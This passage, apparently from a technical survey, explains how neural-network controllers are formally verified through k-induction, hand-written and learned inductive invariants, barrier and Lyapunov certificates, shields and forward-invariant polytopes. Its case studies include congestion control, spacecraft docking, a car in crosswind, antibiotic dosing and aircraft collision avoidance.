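The two Aurora proofs hold for runs of any length, as long as the network conditions last. When conditions are excellent, meaning that delays stay close to their minimum and packets arrive as fast as they leave, Aurora raises its sending rate at least once in every two steps. When conditions are poor, it lowers its rate at least once in every five steps. Poor conditions mean that packets leave at least twice as fast as they arrive while delays stay low, as happens when a network has little buffer space and drops packets instead of queueing them.

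The Pensieve proof is much narrower than its one-line description. Amir and colleagues fix the buffer at four seconds and the last chunk at the second-lowest resolution. They give all eight past chunks the same download time and check 111 values of it, from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. Only the number of remaining chunks varies freely. The proof therefore doesn't cover a download time of 4.05 seconds or a history that mixes fast and slow downloads. The formula also requires only that some other resolution be more likely than the highest one, so a player that samples resolutions from the network's probabilities could still choose the highest.

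Amir and colleagues settled all three DeepRM properties by proving one fact. If the queue contains five identical jobs, either all small or all large, the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the cluster is. Waiting is therefore never its top choice, which is correct when the resources are free but wrong when none are. The earlier tool had already found individual counterexamples with a full cluster, but the proof shows that the controller makes this mistake in every such state.

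### Searching for a bound and ignoring inputs

The earlier tool had shown that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate under excellent conditions, and Amir and colleagues wanted to know by how much. Their invariant search is a binary search over the output. If the worst possible output were −3, a search between −16 and 0 would first rule out outputs of −8 or below, then rule out −4 or below, and then find that −2 or below is possible. It would then narrow the range between −4 and −2 to the precision the user wants.

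A second search varies the inputs. For a chosen upper limit, it looks for the smallest lower limit such that Aurora always lowers its rate when all ten sending ratios lie between the two limits. Amir and colleagues ran this search on several copies of Aurora they had trained on the same data to about the same reward. Some copies failed only if the largest past ratio was at least twice the smallest. For others, the failures depended on the absolute size of the ratios. Networks with similar training rewards can therefore behave differently under conditions the training data didn't cover.

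Amir and colleagues define an invariant as a division of the states into two sets with no transition from the first to the second, which matches the definition of an inductive invariant. The searches return a simpler fact, about one run of the network on a given range of inputs. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) accordingly treats these invariants as boundaries found at k = 1. Such a fact holds at every step whose inputs are in that range, but the searches don't prove that the inputs stay there.

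whiRL 2.0 can also ignore inputs, a technique called abstraction. The user marks inputs that seem irrelevant, and the tool lets them take any value within their bounds. This is another over-approximation, so if the verifier finds a spurious counterexample, the tool goes back to the original query. For DeepRM, Amir and colleagues freed the inputs for processor and memory use.

They use k-induction only for Aurora and Pensieve, because each DeepRM property concerns a single decision and there is no sequence to unroll. They use invariant inference for Aurora and DeepRM, where the useful result is a bound or an inequality that holds across a whole range of states. They don't use it for Pensieve because the query returned UNSAT on the first attempt, with k = 1, so there was no bound to search for.

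### Training a spacecraft controller for the proof

Verification takes more computation as k grows, so it can be better to train a controller that needs only a small k. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, did this for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state is two coordinates relative to the target and two velocities, and the network sets the thrust in each direction. The equations of motion are linear, so the verifier can represent each step without the looseness of the Aurora model.

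The original controller had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Queries about it took a long time, and in many regions the verifier found a counterexample for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started about 0.7 metres from the target, almost at rest, then moved steadily away and turned back only after many steps. A controller that eventually turns back may be acceptable in practice, but proving progress then requires a k large enough to include the whole detour.

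They made four kinds of change:

1. They reduced each hidden layer to 20 neurons and replaced the tanh activations with ReLUs.
2. They stopped giving the network its total speed and the current speed limit as inputs, to discourage irregular paths.
3. They rewarded it for reducing |x| + |y| instead of the straight-line distance, since the verifier can handle the former exactly.
4. They started training runs within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, and halved the distance that counted as docking.

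From the same starting point, the new controller flew almost directly towards the target.

Yang and colleagues automate part of this process by verifying the network repeatedly during training. If the property requires an output above 0 but the verifier can prove only that it stays above −5, the method uses the gap of 5 to adjust the reward. On six control tasks, all seven networks trained this way satisfied their properties, compared with three of seven after ordinary training. The rewards were equal or better. But three of the six properties concern a single action, so these tasks only partly test reasoning over many steps.

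### How k steps can prove progress

Docking is a liveness property, and the number of steps it takes depends on the starting distance. Mandal and colleagues therefore looked for progress within k steps instead of arrival. Let D = |x| + |y| be the distance and V the sum of the absolute velocities in the two directions. They check that, after k steps,

D has fallen by more than ε or V has fallen by more than ε,

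for some fixed ε above zero. The distance alone would not work, because a spacecraft that starts out moving away must brake first.

If the distance never fell from one step to the next, V would have to fall by more than ε in every round of k steps. V can't be negative, so this can't continue forever. If V starts at 0.4 and ε is 0.01, V would be below zero after 40 rounds. With at most 12 steps per round, the distance must therefore fall at some point within 480 steps. V is the kind of decreasing quantity that Turing and Floyd used to prove termination, except that it has to decrease only once every k steps.

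The queries covered positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 in each direction. Mandal and colleagues divided this box into 25 regions and split any region that timed out, ending up with 71. The verifier proved the condition in all of them, with k between 1 and 12 and a median of 3. Half of the regions took less than two seconds, while the slowest took 72 minutes. The regions near the target were the hardest. The condition can't hold at the target with zero velocity because neither quantity can fall there, so the check presumably left out the docking region.

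The argument also requires the condition to hold at every state along the path, so the spacecraft must stay inside the 25-metre box and within the velocity bounds. That is a separate safety property, which the progress queries do not check. Proving it would take an inductive invariant.

Even then, the condition would not prove docking. Suppose a spacecraft alternates between a distance of 10 with V = 0.1 and a distance of 9 with V = 0.2. The distance falls on one step and V falls on the next, so the condition always holds, but the spacecraft never arrives. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that they need a second condition and leave its proof to future work. Whenever the next step brings the spacecraft closer, the distance must later fall at least ε below its current value. As written, this condition also holds in the alternating example, because moving from 10 to 9 is enough. A full proof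 needs one quantity that keeps falling until the spacecraft docks, such as the learned certificate the same group has used to prove docking.

### Approaches that gave no guarantee

Mandal and colleagues also report four failed attempts at this task. The first used polar coordinates, which make the straight-line distance a single variable and the progress condition very short. They trained a controller in these coordinates, but the equations of motion became highly nonlinear, and the piecewise-linear approximations they tried were too complex to verify.

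They also tried to compute a chain of sets from the starting states to the docking region, with each set containing everything reachable from the previous one in k steps. They couldn't find a chain that ended inside the docking region. When they worked backwards from that region, they struggled to find large enough sets of states from which the spacecraft was certain to reach the next set.

In the fourth attempt, they divided positions and velocities into a grid of cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first could reach the second in one step. If the graph had no cycles and no path left the grid, the spacecraft would have to dock. But the graph had cycles even after they made the cells smaller, and every cell had a path out of the grid. An arrow requires only one suitable state, so a path can enter a cell at one state and leave from another. In one such path,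 the spacecraft approaches the target through three cells and then moves into a cell where one velocity has changed sign, which takes it away again.

### When a larger k helps

A larger k helps when every step without progress uses up something limited. In the example with two readings, each failure to raise the rate requires the readings to fall by 0.6, so k = 2 is enough. If the constant in the formula were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the proof would need k = 4, because three falls of 0.3 still fit between 1 and 0. If the constant were 0, the output would be zero whenever the readings didn't change, so the controller might never raise the rate and no k would work.

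These case studies provide little evidence about unreachable states, the usual obstacle to k-induction. Aurora can start in any state, so it has no unreachable ones. In the docking task, Mandal and colleagues require progress from every state in the box. If any state can be initial, a single bad state refutes a safety property, so k = 1 is enough to decide it. The proofs for Aurora and the spacecraft use larger values of k to allow for slow responses. The only safety property listed under k-induction is Pensieve's, with k = 1. Therefore, unlike the proof for the controller with a delayed command, none of these proofs uses earlier good states to exclude an unreachable one.

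The size of the query limits k. Pensieve has 384 neurons, and its proof took about 20 minutes with a single copy of the network. At k = 12, the retrained docking controller gives a query with 480 hidden neurons, whereas the original would have given 6,144. Dividing the states into regions reduces the computation because each region can use its own k, so only the difficult ones need many copies. But this gets harder as the number of state variables grows. Cutting each variable's range in half gives 16 regions for the spacecraft, which has four variables, and would give 4,096 for the quadrotor in the reachability competition, which has 12.

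## A hand-written invariant for a car in crosswind

k-induction can need many copies of the network, whereas an inductive invariant needs only one, provided somebody can find it. For a car on a straight road in a crosswind, the invariant fits on one line. Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore posed this problem in 1990 for a conventional controller. Daggitt and colleagues gave the car a neural network instead and proved in four proof assistants that it never leaves the road. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof that a person has written.

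### Dividing the proof at the network

The proof has two parts, joined by a condition ψ on the controller:

- The trained network satisfies ψ.
- Every controller that satisfies ψ keeps the car on the road.

Marabou proves the first part, which concerns a single run of the network, not the loop or the car. A person proves the second part in the proof assistant by induction over time, without using the network's weights. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to repeat the first part.

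Daggitt and colleagues connect the two with Vehicle, a language for writing conditions on networks. Its compiler turns one text into a penalty for training, queries for Marabou and a file for the proof assistant (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL or Imandra). In that file the network is an unknown function and ψ is an assumption about it. Representing the trained network itself in a proof assistant isn't practical yet. Earlier attempts had trouble scaling and supported only three operators, while PyTorch, a standard library for building networks, has about 3,500.

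### The car and its invariant

The state consists of the wind speed w, the car's distance p from the middle of the road, its sideways velocity v and the latest sensor reading s. At each step the wind shifts by at most 1, and the sensor errs by at most 0.25:

w' = w + shift
p' = p + v + w'
s' = p' + error
v' = v + c(s', s)

Here c is the network. It receives the new reading and the previous one and outputs a change in velocity. The road extends 3 units to either side of the middle. The condition ψ is

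|c(s', s) + 2s' − s| < 1.25 whenever |s'| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25.

The property |p| < 3 is not inductive by itself. A car in the middle of the road with a velocity of 5 and no wind satisfies it, but leaves the road one step later. The missing fact is about p + v + w, the position the car will reach next if the wind doesn't change. The invariant is

|p| < 3,  |p + v + w| < 2,  |s − p| ≤ 0.25.

The machine-checked induction by Daggitt and colleagues accompanies an earlier paper on Vehicle. The update rules above lead to the following proof.

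Start holds if all four numbers are 0 at the beginning, and Safe holds because |p| < 3 is part of the invariant. Step requires an argument for each of the three conditions:

1. The new position is p' = (p + v + w) + shift, so |p'| is below 2 + 1 = 3.
2. The new reading is within 0.25 of p' by the sensor rule. Both readings are therefore within 3.25, and ψ applies to them.
3. The second update rule gives v + w' = p' − p, so p' + v' + w' = 2p' − p + c(s', s). Write e' and e for the new and old sensor errors, so that p' = s' − e' and p = s − e. The sum becomes (c(s', s) + 2s' − s) − 2e' + e, which is below 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2 in absolute value.

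For example, suppose all four numbers are 0 and a gust of 1 hits the car. The car moves to p = 1, and the sensor may show 1.25. A controller that always outputs s − 2s' would output −2.5. Suppose the network outputs −3.7 instead, which ψ allows because the difference is 1.2. The predicted next position is then 1 − 3.7 + 1 = −1.7. If the wind now shifts by 1 the other way, the car moves to −2.7, which is still on the road.

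The condition limits the network to the margin left by the other disturbances. Of the 3 units between the middle and the edge, the next gust can take up 1 and the sensor errors 0.75, leaving 1.25 for the network. If the sensor could err by 0.5, only 0.5 would be left for the network, and at an error of two thirds, nothing would be left.

The invariant sets no limit on the wind speed. A hundred gusts of 1 in the same direction take w to 100, and the car stays on the road because v is then close to −100. No box can express this, because any box that contains both the start and this state also contains w = 100 with v = 0, from which the car leaves the road at once. A tool that computes reachable sets step by step would also produce ever larger sets, unless somebody first replaced v and w by their sum.

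k-induction could have supplied the missing facts here. With k = 3, the last two readings before the final step are certain to be accurate, and the next position is 2p₂ − p₁ + c(s₂, s₁) + shift, which stays below 3 for the same reason as before. The harder part for a person is choosing a ψ that is strong enough for the induction and that a trained network can also meet.

### Dosing an antibiotic

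The car moves in separate steps, but the concentration of a drug in the blood changes continuously, so a safety proof also has to cover the time between doses. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) give such a proof in *Vancomycert* for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, and Daggitt and colleagues use the same dosing device as their main case study in Rocq. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, and too little may fail to cure the infection. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. It chooses a dose at regular intervals based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

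The model treats the body as a single volume V. A dose D given at time 0 produces the concentration

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum over all doses so far.

The goal is to keep the total below a limit at all times. For a current concentration c, the condition on the network is

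c + (peak concentration from the new dose) ≤ limit.

The proof is by induction on the number of doses. The interval between doses must be at least as long as the time to the peak, so when the device gives a new dose, every earlier dose's contribution is already falling. From then on, the earlier doses contribute at most c and the new one at most its peak. The total therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

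The file that Vehicle exported to Rocq uses kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10, a limit of 30 and an interval of 2. With these values, the concentration peaks after 0.25 time units, and each unit of dose adds at most 0.0415 to it. At a concentration of 20, the network may therefore give at most about 241 units.

The formula contains exponentials, but for fixed constants they are numbers, so the condition is linear in the network's input and output and Marabou can check it. The numbers can be irrational, so Vehicle uses upper and lower approximations, which are proved correct in Rocq. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines and uses around 200 definitions and lemmas from mathematical libraries. It holds for any distinct positive kₐ and kₑ. The Marabou check is for specific values, so a patient with other constants needs a new check.

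Marabou cannot handle the strict inequalities that come from negating a condition with ≤, so Sirman and colleagues prove a strict version of the condition for concentrations up to 99% of the limit. Above that, the network must give a dose below 0.001, which they count as zero. A real device would have to round such doses down to zero for the theorem to apply exactly.

The theorem also ignores any drug that was in the blood before treatment, except when choosing the first dose. After that, it adds up only the doses that the controller has given. With the constants above, less than 0.1% of the initial amount remains when the second dose is due, so the omission hardly matters, but it could matter for a drug that the body eliminates slowly. If the device measures the true concentration each time, the same argument should still work, because the initial amount only falls.

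Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them. The theorem doesn't establish this either, since it sets only an upper limit, which a controller that gives almost no drug would satisfy. Sirman and colleagues also note that more accurate models of vancomycin divide the body into several compartments.

### Conditions from existing proofs about aircraft

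For some systems, control engineers have already proved which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns such proofs into conditions on a network. Its method, VerSAILLE, starts from a control envelope, a rule that lists all permitted actions in each state. Someone must first prove that every controller within the envelope is safe forever. This proof includes an inductive invariant and is written in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with differential equations.

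A simplified cruise control shows how the condition arises. Let d be the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres and u the speed in metres per second at which the gap is closing. The car can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes one decision per second. The invariant is d > u²/10, which means the car can still avoid a crash by braking. At u = 10 the car needs more than 10 metres. Coasting for one second uses up another 10, so the car must brake unless the gap exceeds 20 metres.

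VerSAILLE then uses a verifier to search for a state inside the invariant in which the network chooses an action outside the envelope. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the existing proof that the system stays safe for all time also applies with the network in control. The query doesn't include the plant's equations because that proof already accounts for them.

The query contains terms such as u², which most network verifiers don't accept. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, to handle them. It encloses each curved boundary with straight pieces on both sides, passes the resulting linear queries to an ordinary verifier and checks any counterexample against the exact formula. It also groups the cases so the verifier doesn't examine the same inputs repeatedly. For the aircraft study below, a simple expansion of the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion queries, while Mosaic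 produced 19,000.

The study examined networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. There is a separate network for each previous piece of advice, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions, defined by separation limits of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and others had proved safe, and considered only intruders in level flight. They found two networks safe and six unsafe:

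| Previous advice | Result | Hours | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
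| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The times for the unsafe networks are long because the tool listed every region with a counterexample. It took between 2 and 83 minutes to find the first counterexample.

A counterexample shows that the network leaves the envelope, but this need not lead to a collision, because an envelope can forbid harmless actions. Teuber and colleagues therefore also give concrete encounters that end badly. In one, the network's advice to the pilot changes from climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more to descending at the same rate. A near collision follows 6 seconds later, although better advice could have avoided it.

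The two safe results don't cover the networks' "clear of conflict" output, and a less thorough search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

In another case study, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in changing wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it failed under unlikely sequences of gusts. They discovered this only through verification.

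Daggitt and colleagues point out that VerSAILLE's two proofs come from separate tools and that the step joining them is done only on paper. Teuber and colleagues object that Vehicle can import only linear conditions, which rules out many realistic plants. Daggitt and colleagues reply that Vehicle's language now supports nonlinear conditions but cannot yet connect to the verifiers that handle them.

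### Checking a proposed invariant automatically

In the car proof, a person has to supply both the invariant and the condition on the network. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, automate the second task. The user proposes an invariant Inv, and the algorithm looks for a condition called Bridge that satisfies two formulas:

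- Inv(s) ∧ a = N(s) ⇒ Bridge(s, a)
- Bridge(s, a) ∧ Env(s, a, s') ⇒ Inv(s')

Here a is the network's action and Env describes how the environment responds. Bridge has the same role as ψ in the car proof. A network verifier checks the first formula, and an SMT solver, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, checks the second. Together, the two formulas imply Step.

The bridge has to include the state as well as the action. If it contains only the range of actions, the check can fail, as in the earlier example x' = x + a with a = −x/2 and the interval [−4, 4]. The algorithm then splits the interval at its midpoint. For x between 0 and 4, the action lies between −2 and 0, so x' lies between −2 and 4, inside the candidate. The other half is symmetric, so a single split completes the proof.

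The algorithm splits pieces until each one passes. If it finds a piece from which every possible successor lies outside the candidate, it reports that the candidate is not inductive. It may keep splitting forever, although this did not happen in the experiments.

Zhou and Tripakis tested it on a point that a network steers through a plane. The candidate invariant was the rectangle 0.25 ≤ x ≤ 0.95, 0.55 ≤ y ≤ 0.95. They compared the algorithm with a single query to the SMT solver Z3, with a limit of one hour. In the noisy version, an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each movement. The times are in seconds:

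| Neurons in each of two layers | Single query | Split query | Single query, noisy | Split query, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 51.6 | 0.7 | 39.7 | 0.8 |
| 48 | 410.1 | 0.5 | 3,002.2 | 0.4 |
| 56 | 1,203.8 | 0.4 | timeout | 0.5 |
| 64 | timeout | 0.8 | timeout | 0.6 |
| 128 | timeout | 2.2 (refuted) | timeout | 1.4 |
| 1,024 | timeout | 1.9 | timeout | 5.2 |

In the refuted case the network may still be safe, but the user would have to propose another invariant.

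The time depends more on the number of splits than on the size of the network. Without noise, the network with 1,024 neurons per layer needed 38 splits, while the one with 128 needed 64. But these tests have only two state variables, and each additional variable would double the number of pieces per split. The implementation also accepts only candidates made of boxes, so it couldn't handle the car's invariant unless someone first rewrote the system in terms of p, p + v + w and the sensor error.

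### What the proofs cost and what they assume

The method's main drawback is the expert labour it requires. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that the time needed to find a condition like ψ and prove that it suffices limits the method's appeal in industry, except where safety makes it necessary. Later projects can reuse some of this work, because for the Rocq proof Daggitt and colleagues had to add a theory of tensors (arrays of numbers) and a result about the derivative of a maximum to the public libraries. Teuber and colleagues identify a different bottleneck, the shortage of available neural controllers that are safe for unlimited time.

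A proof assistant checks the induction but accepts the condition on the network as an axiom. An error in Marabou or in the Vehicle compiler could therefore invalidate the result without the proof assistant detecting it. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file that Marabou checked, so Agda and Rocq can detect whether the file has changed. The connections to Isabelle and Imandra don't have this feature yet.

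The published files for the car appear to contain a translation error. The controller first scales each sensor reading x to (x + 4)/8. The Agda and Imandra files contain this formula, but the printed Rocq file omits the brackets, so under the usual precedence rules it computes x + 4/8. For x = 2, the results are 0.75 and 2.5. The Rocq axiom is therefore about different network inputs from the Agda axiom, and checking one doesn't justify the other. The induction succeeds in both cases because it uses only the axiom.

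The proof also depends on the model of the plant. The model allows the wind to reach any speed and the car to move sideways just as fast to compensate, which no real car can do. It also describes the car's position only once per step. Daggitt and colleagues say that differential equations would be a better model and that they chose discrete steps for simplicity. A more realistic model would limit wind and steering, and the invariant would have to change.

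These proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds almost every result. In the car proof, the errors add up to exactly the permitted 2 units, so the induction leaves no room for rounding. If rounding changes the network's output by at most δ, it is enough to verify the condition with 1.25 − δ in place of 1.25. The strict inequality guarantees some margin, because the network is continuous and its permitted inputs form a closed box, but that margin could be smaller than the rounding error. The value of δ must therefore be proven for the hardware in the car, where even the order of additions can affect the result.

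Rounding can also affect the verification, because Marabou computes in floating point. Newer versions of such tools can output a proof with their answer, and Daggitt and colleagues expect that proof assistants will be able to check these proofs instead of relying on an axiom. This would remove the need to trust Marabou's calculations, but the checked proof would be about the real-valued network, so applying it to the program in the car would still require a bound on δ.

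## Invariants learned or computed for a controller

A person had to find the invariant for the car in crosswind. Researchers have automated this search in two main ways. One is to train a function whose low values mark out an invariant and then have a verifier check it. The other is to choose a region with flat faces and use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, to prove that the system can't leave it.

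### Barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function B assigns a number to every state. It proves safety if three conditions hold for every state x and every successor x':

- If x is an initial state, B(x) ≤ 0.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0.
- If x is a bad state, B(x) > 0.

These conditions are Start, Step and Safe for the set of states where B is at most 0, so this set is an inductive invariant. Conversely, for any inductive invariant without bad states, the function that is 0 inside the set and 1 outside is a barrier function. Anything that can be proved with a barrier function can therefore also be proved with an invariant. The advantage of barrier functions is that B can be a neural network, so the boundary of the set can take almost any shape and training can adjust it gradually.

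The function B = x² + y² − 2 describes the invariant disc of radius √2 for the rotating system from the earlier sections, where no box works as an invariant.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system converges to a target state. V is zero at that state, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step. For the rotating system, V = x² + y² works, because each step multiplies it by 0.9025. A proof that a system reaches a goal region in finite time requires V to fall by at least a fixed positive amount ε at each step outside the region. Otherwise V could take the values 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, always falling but never reaching 1.

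Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine both kinds of function for the docking spacecraft, for which k-induction had shown progress but not arrival. Their certificate is a function V with constants α > β and ε > 0 such that:

- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x.
- V(x) ≥ α for every bad state x.
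- If V(x) ≤ β and x is outside the goal region, then V(x') ≤ V(x) − ε.

Until the spacecraft arrives, V can't rise above β, so the spacecraft never enters a bad state. If V is never below some number m, the spacecraft must also arrive within (β − m)/ε steps.

### The docking task

The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms, and its thrusters can push with up to 1 newton along each axis. Its speed must stay below 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance from the target. The goal region is a square that extends 0.35 metres from the target along each axis. The spacecraft can start at rest anywhere in a larger square, and being more than 1 metre outside this square along either axis also counts as a bad state.

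Obeying the speed limit is harder than docking. Mandal and colleagues first trained controllers of several sizes without a certificate and simulated 4,000 runs of each. The controller with two layers of 16 neurons always docked but obeyed the speed limit in only 30% of runs. The one with two layers of 64 neurons docked and obeyed the limit in every run, but the one with two layers of 200 broke the limit in 8% of runs.

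The proof uses a controller with two layers of 20 neurons and a certificate with two layers of 30. Every controller that docked reliably took at least 50 steps on average. Unrolling this controller for 50 steps would produce a query with 2,000 hidden neurons. A query about the certificate has 160, because it needs one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, one for V(x) and one for V(x').

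### Training against counterexamples

Training and verification alternate in a loop:

1. Train an initial controller by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Train the controller and the certificate together until no sampled state violates the conditions.
3. Use Marabou, the network verifier from the earlier case studies, to search all states for a violation.
4. If it finds one, add several nearby states to the samples and return to step 2.

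The loop ends with a proof when Marabou finds no violation. In step 2, each sampled state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β adds a penalty of

ReLU(V(x') − V(x) + ε + δ),

where δ is a safety margin. The proof requires V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step, but the training asks for a fall of 10⁻⁴, so that small errors between the samples don't break the condition.

Some methods stop after the second step, assuming that violations become rarer as the amount of data grows. Researchers have used them for groups of agents and for controllers that work from camera images, where a complete check may be impossible. The spacecraft experiments show that a certificate can pass on every sample and still not prove safety. For starting positions within 2 metres of the target along each axis, the loop needed 3 to 10 rounds, with an average of 4.8. In every round except the last, the certificate satisfied the conditions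 on all samples, but Marabou still found a state that violated them.

Mandal and colleagues also made training easier with a filter, a few lines of code around the network that set V to −10 in the goal region and 1.2 in the bad region. With β = 1 and α just above 1, the condition on bad states then holds automatically, and the network only has to learn V outside those two regions. They made five attempts, each limited to 12 hours, for each of five starting squares, which extended 1 to 5 metres from the target along each axis. One of the 25 attempts succeeded without the filter, and 12 succeeded with it: all ten at 1 and 2 metres, and two of the five at 3 metres.

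### Extending the certified region in stages

To go beyond 3 metres, Mandal and colleagues trained a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate. The first brings the spacecraft to the target from nearby. The next starts farther out and only has to reach a state that the first certificate covers, where that certificate's V is at most β. At run time, the software evaluates the certificates to decide when to hand over to the next controller.

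| Distance covered along each axis | Controllers in the chain | Fastest total time | Mean total time | Successful attempts at the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 | 1.0 h | 1.8 h | 2 of 5 |
| 5 m | 2 | 1.8 h | 3.0 h | 5 of 5 |
| 7 m | 3 | 2.5 h | 2.8 h | 5 of 5 |
| 9 m | 4 | 3.6 h | 4.4 h | 5 of 5 |
| 11 m | 5 | 5.7 h | 7.7 h | 5 of 5 |

Even the mean times include only the fastest of five attempts at each earlier stage, so the total computation time was larger. The largest certified square measures 22 by 22 metres, and its corners are 15.6 metres from the target. In the original benchmark, the spacecraft starts 150 metres away. Further stages might close this gap, but nobody has shown how the computation time grows over such a distance.

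The proof of arrival also gives only a loose bound on the number of steps. If V lies between −10 and 1 outside the goal, a fall of 10⁻⁷ per step guarantees arrival only within 110 million steps, while the simulated controllers typically took 50 to 60. A larger ε would tighten the bound but make the certificate harder to train.

### Letting the barrier function rise for a few steps

A barrier function can be easier to find if its value may rise temporarily. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, train networks to satisfy four conditions for a chosen k and ε:

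- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state.
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε for every bad state.
- One step raises B by at most ε, wherever B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε.
- After k steps B is no higher than before, wherever B(x) ≤ 0.

B is therefore at most 0 at every k-th step. Between those steps it can rise by at most (k − 1)ε, which is not enough to reach a bad state. For k = 2, it is enough to check the third condition only where B(x) ≤ 0.

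For the rotating system, the k-inductive barrier function needs only the starting square, whereas the minimal search for recurrent agents had to construct an eight-pointed star. Let B be the larger of |x| and |y|, minus 1, so that B ≤ 0 describes the starting square. One step takes the corner (1, 1) to (0, 1.34), which raises B from 0 to 0.34, so B is not an ordinary barrier function. But after two steps B is no higher than before. With k = 2 and ε = 0.35, all four conditions hold, which proves the limit of 1.5 on both coordinates.

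Wooding and colleagues' main example is a system with two state variables and no neural controller. The barrier function is a network with four hidden neurons. The first candidate failed, and the second passed after they added 20 states near the counterexample. The second candidate was valid for k = 2 but not for k = 1, though some other function might work for k = 1. Another example, with k = 3, needed seven rounds. They report that k-inductive functions generally took fewer rounds than ordinary ones, but they give no figures.

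Their theorem assumes that the system never leaves the square from −2 to 2 in which they check the conditions. But in the main example, a run from the initial state (1, −1.5) leaves it within a few dozen steps. Both coordinates keep growing after that, so this run never reaches the bad region, but the verified conditions only cover the time before it leaves the square.

### A verified program as a backup

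An invariant can also protect an unverified network, through an arrangement called a shield. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues introduced this method in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They searched for a simple program, such as a linear formula, that imitates the network, and for an inductive invariant that proves the program safe. If one program could not cover all the initial states, they added another for the rest. While the system runs, a monitor predicts the state the network's next action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the system takes the action. Otherwise, the program chooses the action.

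In the simplified cruise control from the previous section, the program would just brake. Suppose the gap is 18 metres, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the network outputs a command to coast for one second. Coasting would leave a gap of 8 metres at the same speed, less than the 10 metres that the invariant requires. The shield therefore brakes, which leaves a gap of 10.5 metres at a closing speed of 5 metres per second, well inside the invariant.

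The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the network can have any size, and engineers can retrain it without a new proof. But the guarantee requires a correct prediction at every step. If the invariant is small, the program will intervene often, and the system loses the network's better performance. Mandal and colleagues avoid this by changing the network until it satisfies the certificate, but they have to repeat the verification after every change.

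### Checking a box one face at a time

The second approach, for plants that move continuously, starts from the shape of the region and needs no learned function. Control theorists call a set forward invariant if the system never leaves it once inside. Nagumo proved that checking the boundary is enough. If the motion at every boundary point leads inward or along the boundary, no path can leave the set.

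Proving that a box is invariant takes one check per face. A variable must not be rising on the face where it is at its upper limit, or falling on the face where it is at its lower limit. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, carry out these checks with interval arithmetic and a verifier that bounds the network's output by linear functions of the state.

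Checking each face separately keeps part of the link between states and commands that the failed proof for x' = x + a lacked. For example, if the controller applies u = −3x on the interval from −1 to 1, the check at x = 1 uses only the command −3 instead of the whole range from −3 to 3.

A box with n variables has 2n faces, so the check computes 2n bounds. If they all have the right sign, the box is forward invariant. If the bounds are exact, a wrong sign proves that the box is not invariant. In practice the bounds are over-approximations, so a failed check is inconclusive.

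### From a box to a polytope

Many systems have no invariant box, whatever the controller does. For example, suppose a controller sets the acceleration of an object with position p and velocity v. At the corner p = 1, v = 1 of a box, the object is moving outward, and it leaves the box because no acceleration can change its velocity instantly. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) solves this problem by adding dimensions.

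In their example the acceleration is −2p − 3v. The candidate is the hexagon

|p| ≤ 1,  |v| ≤ 1,  |p + v| ≤ 1,

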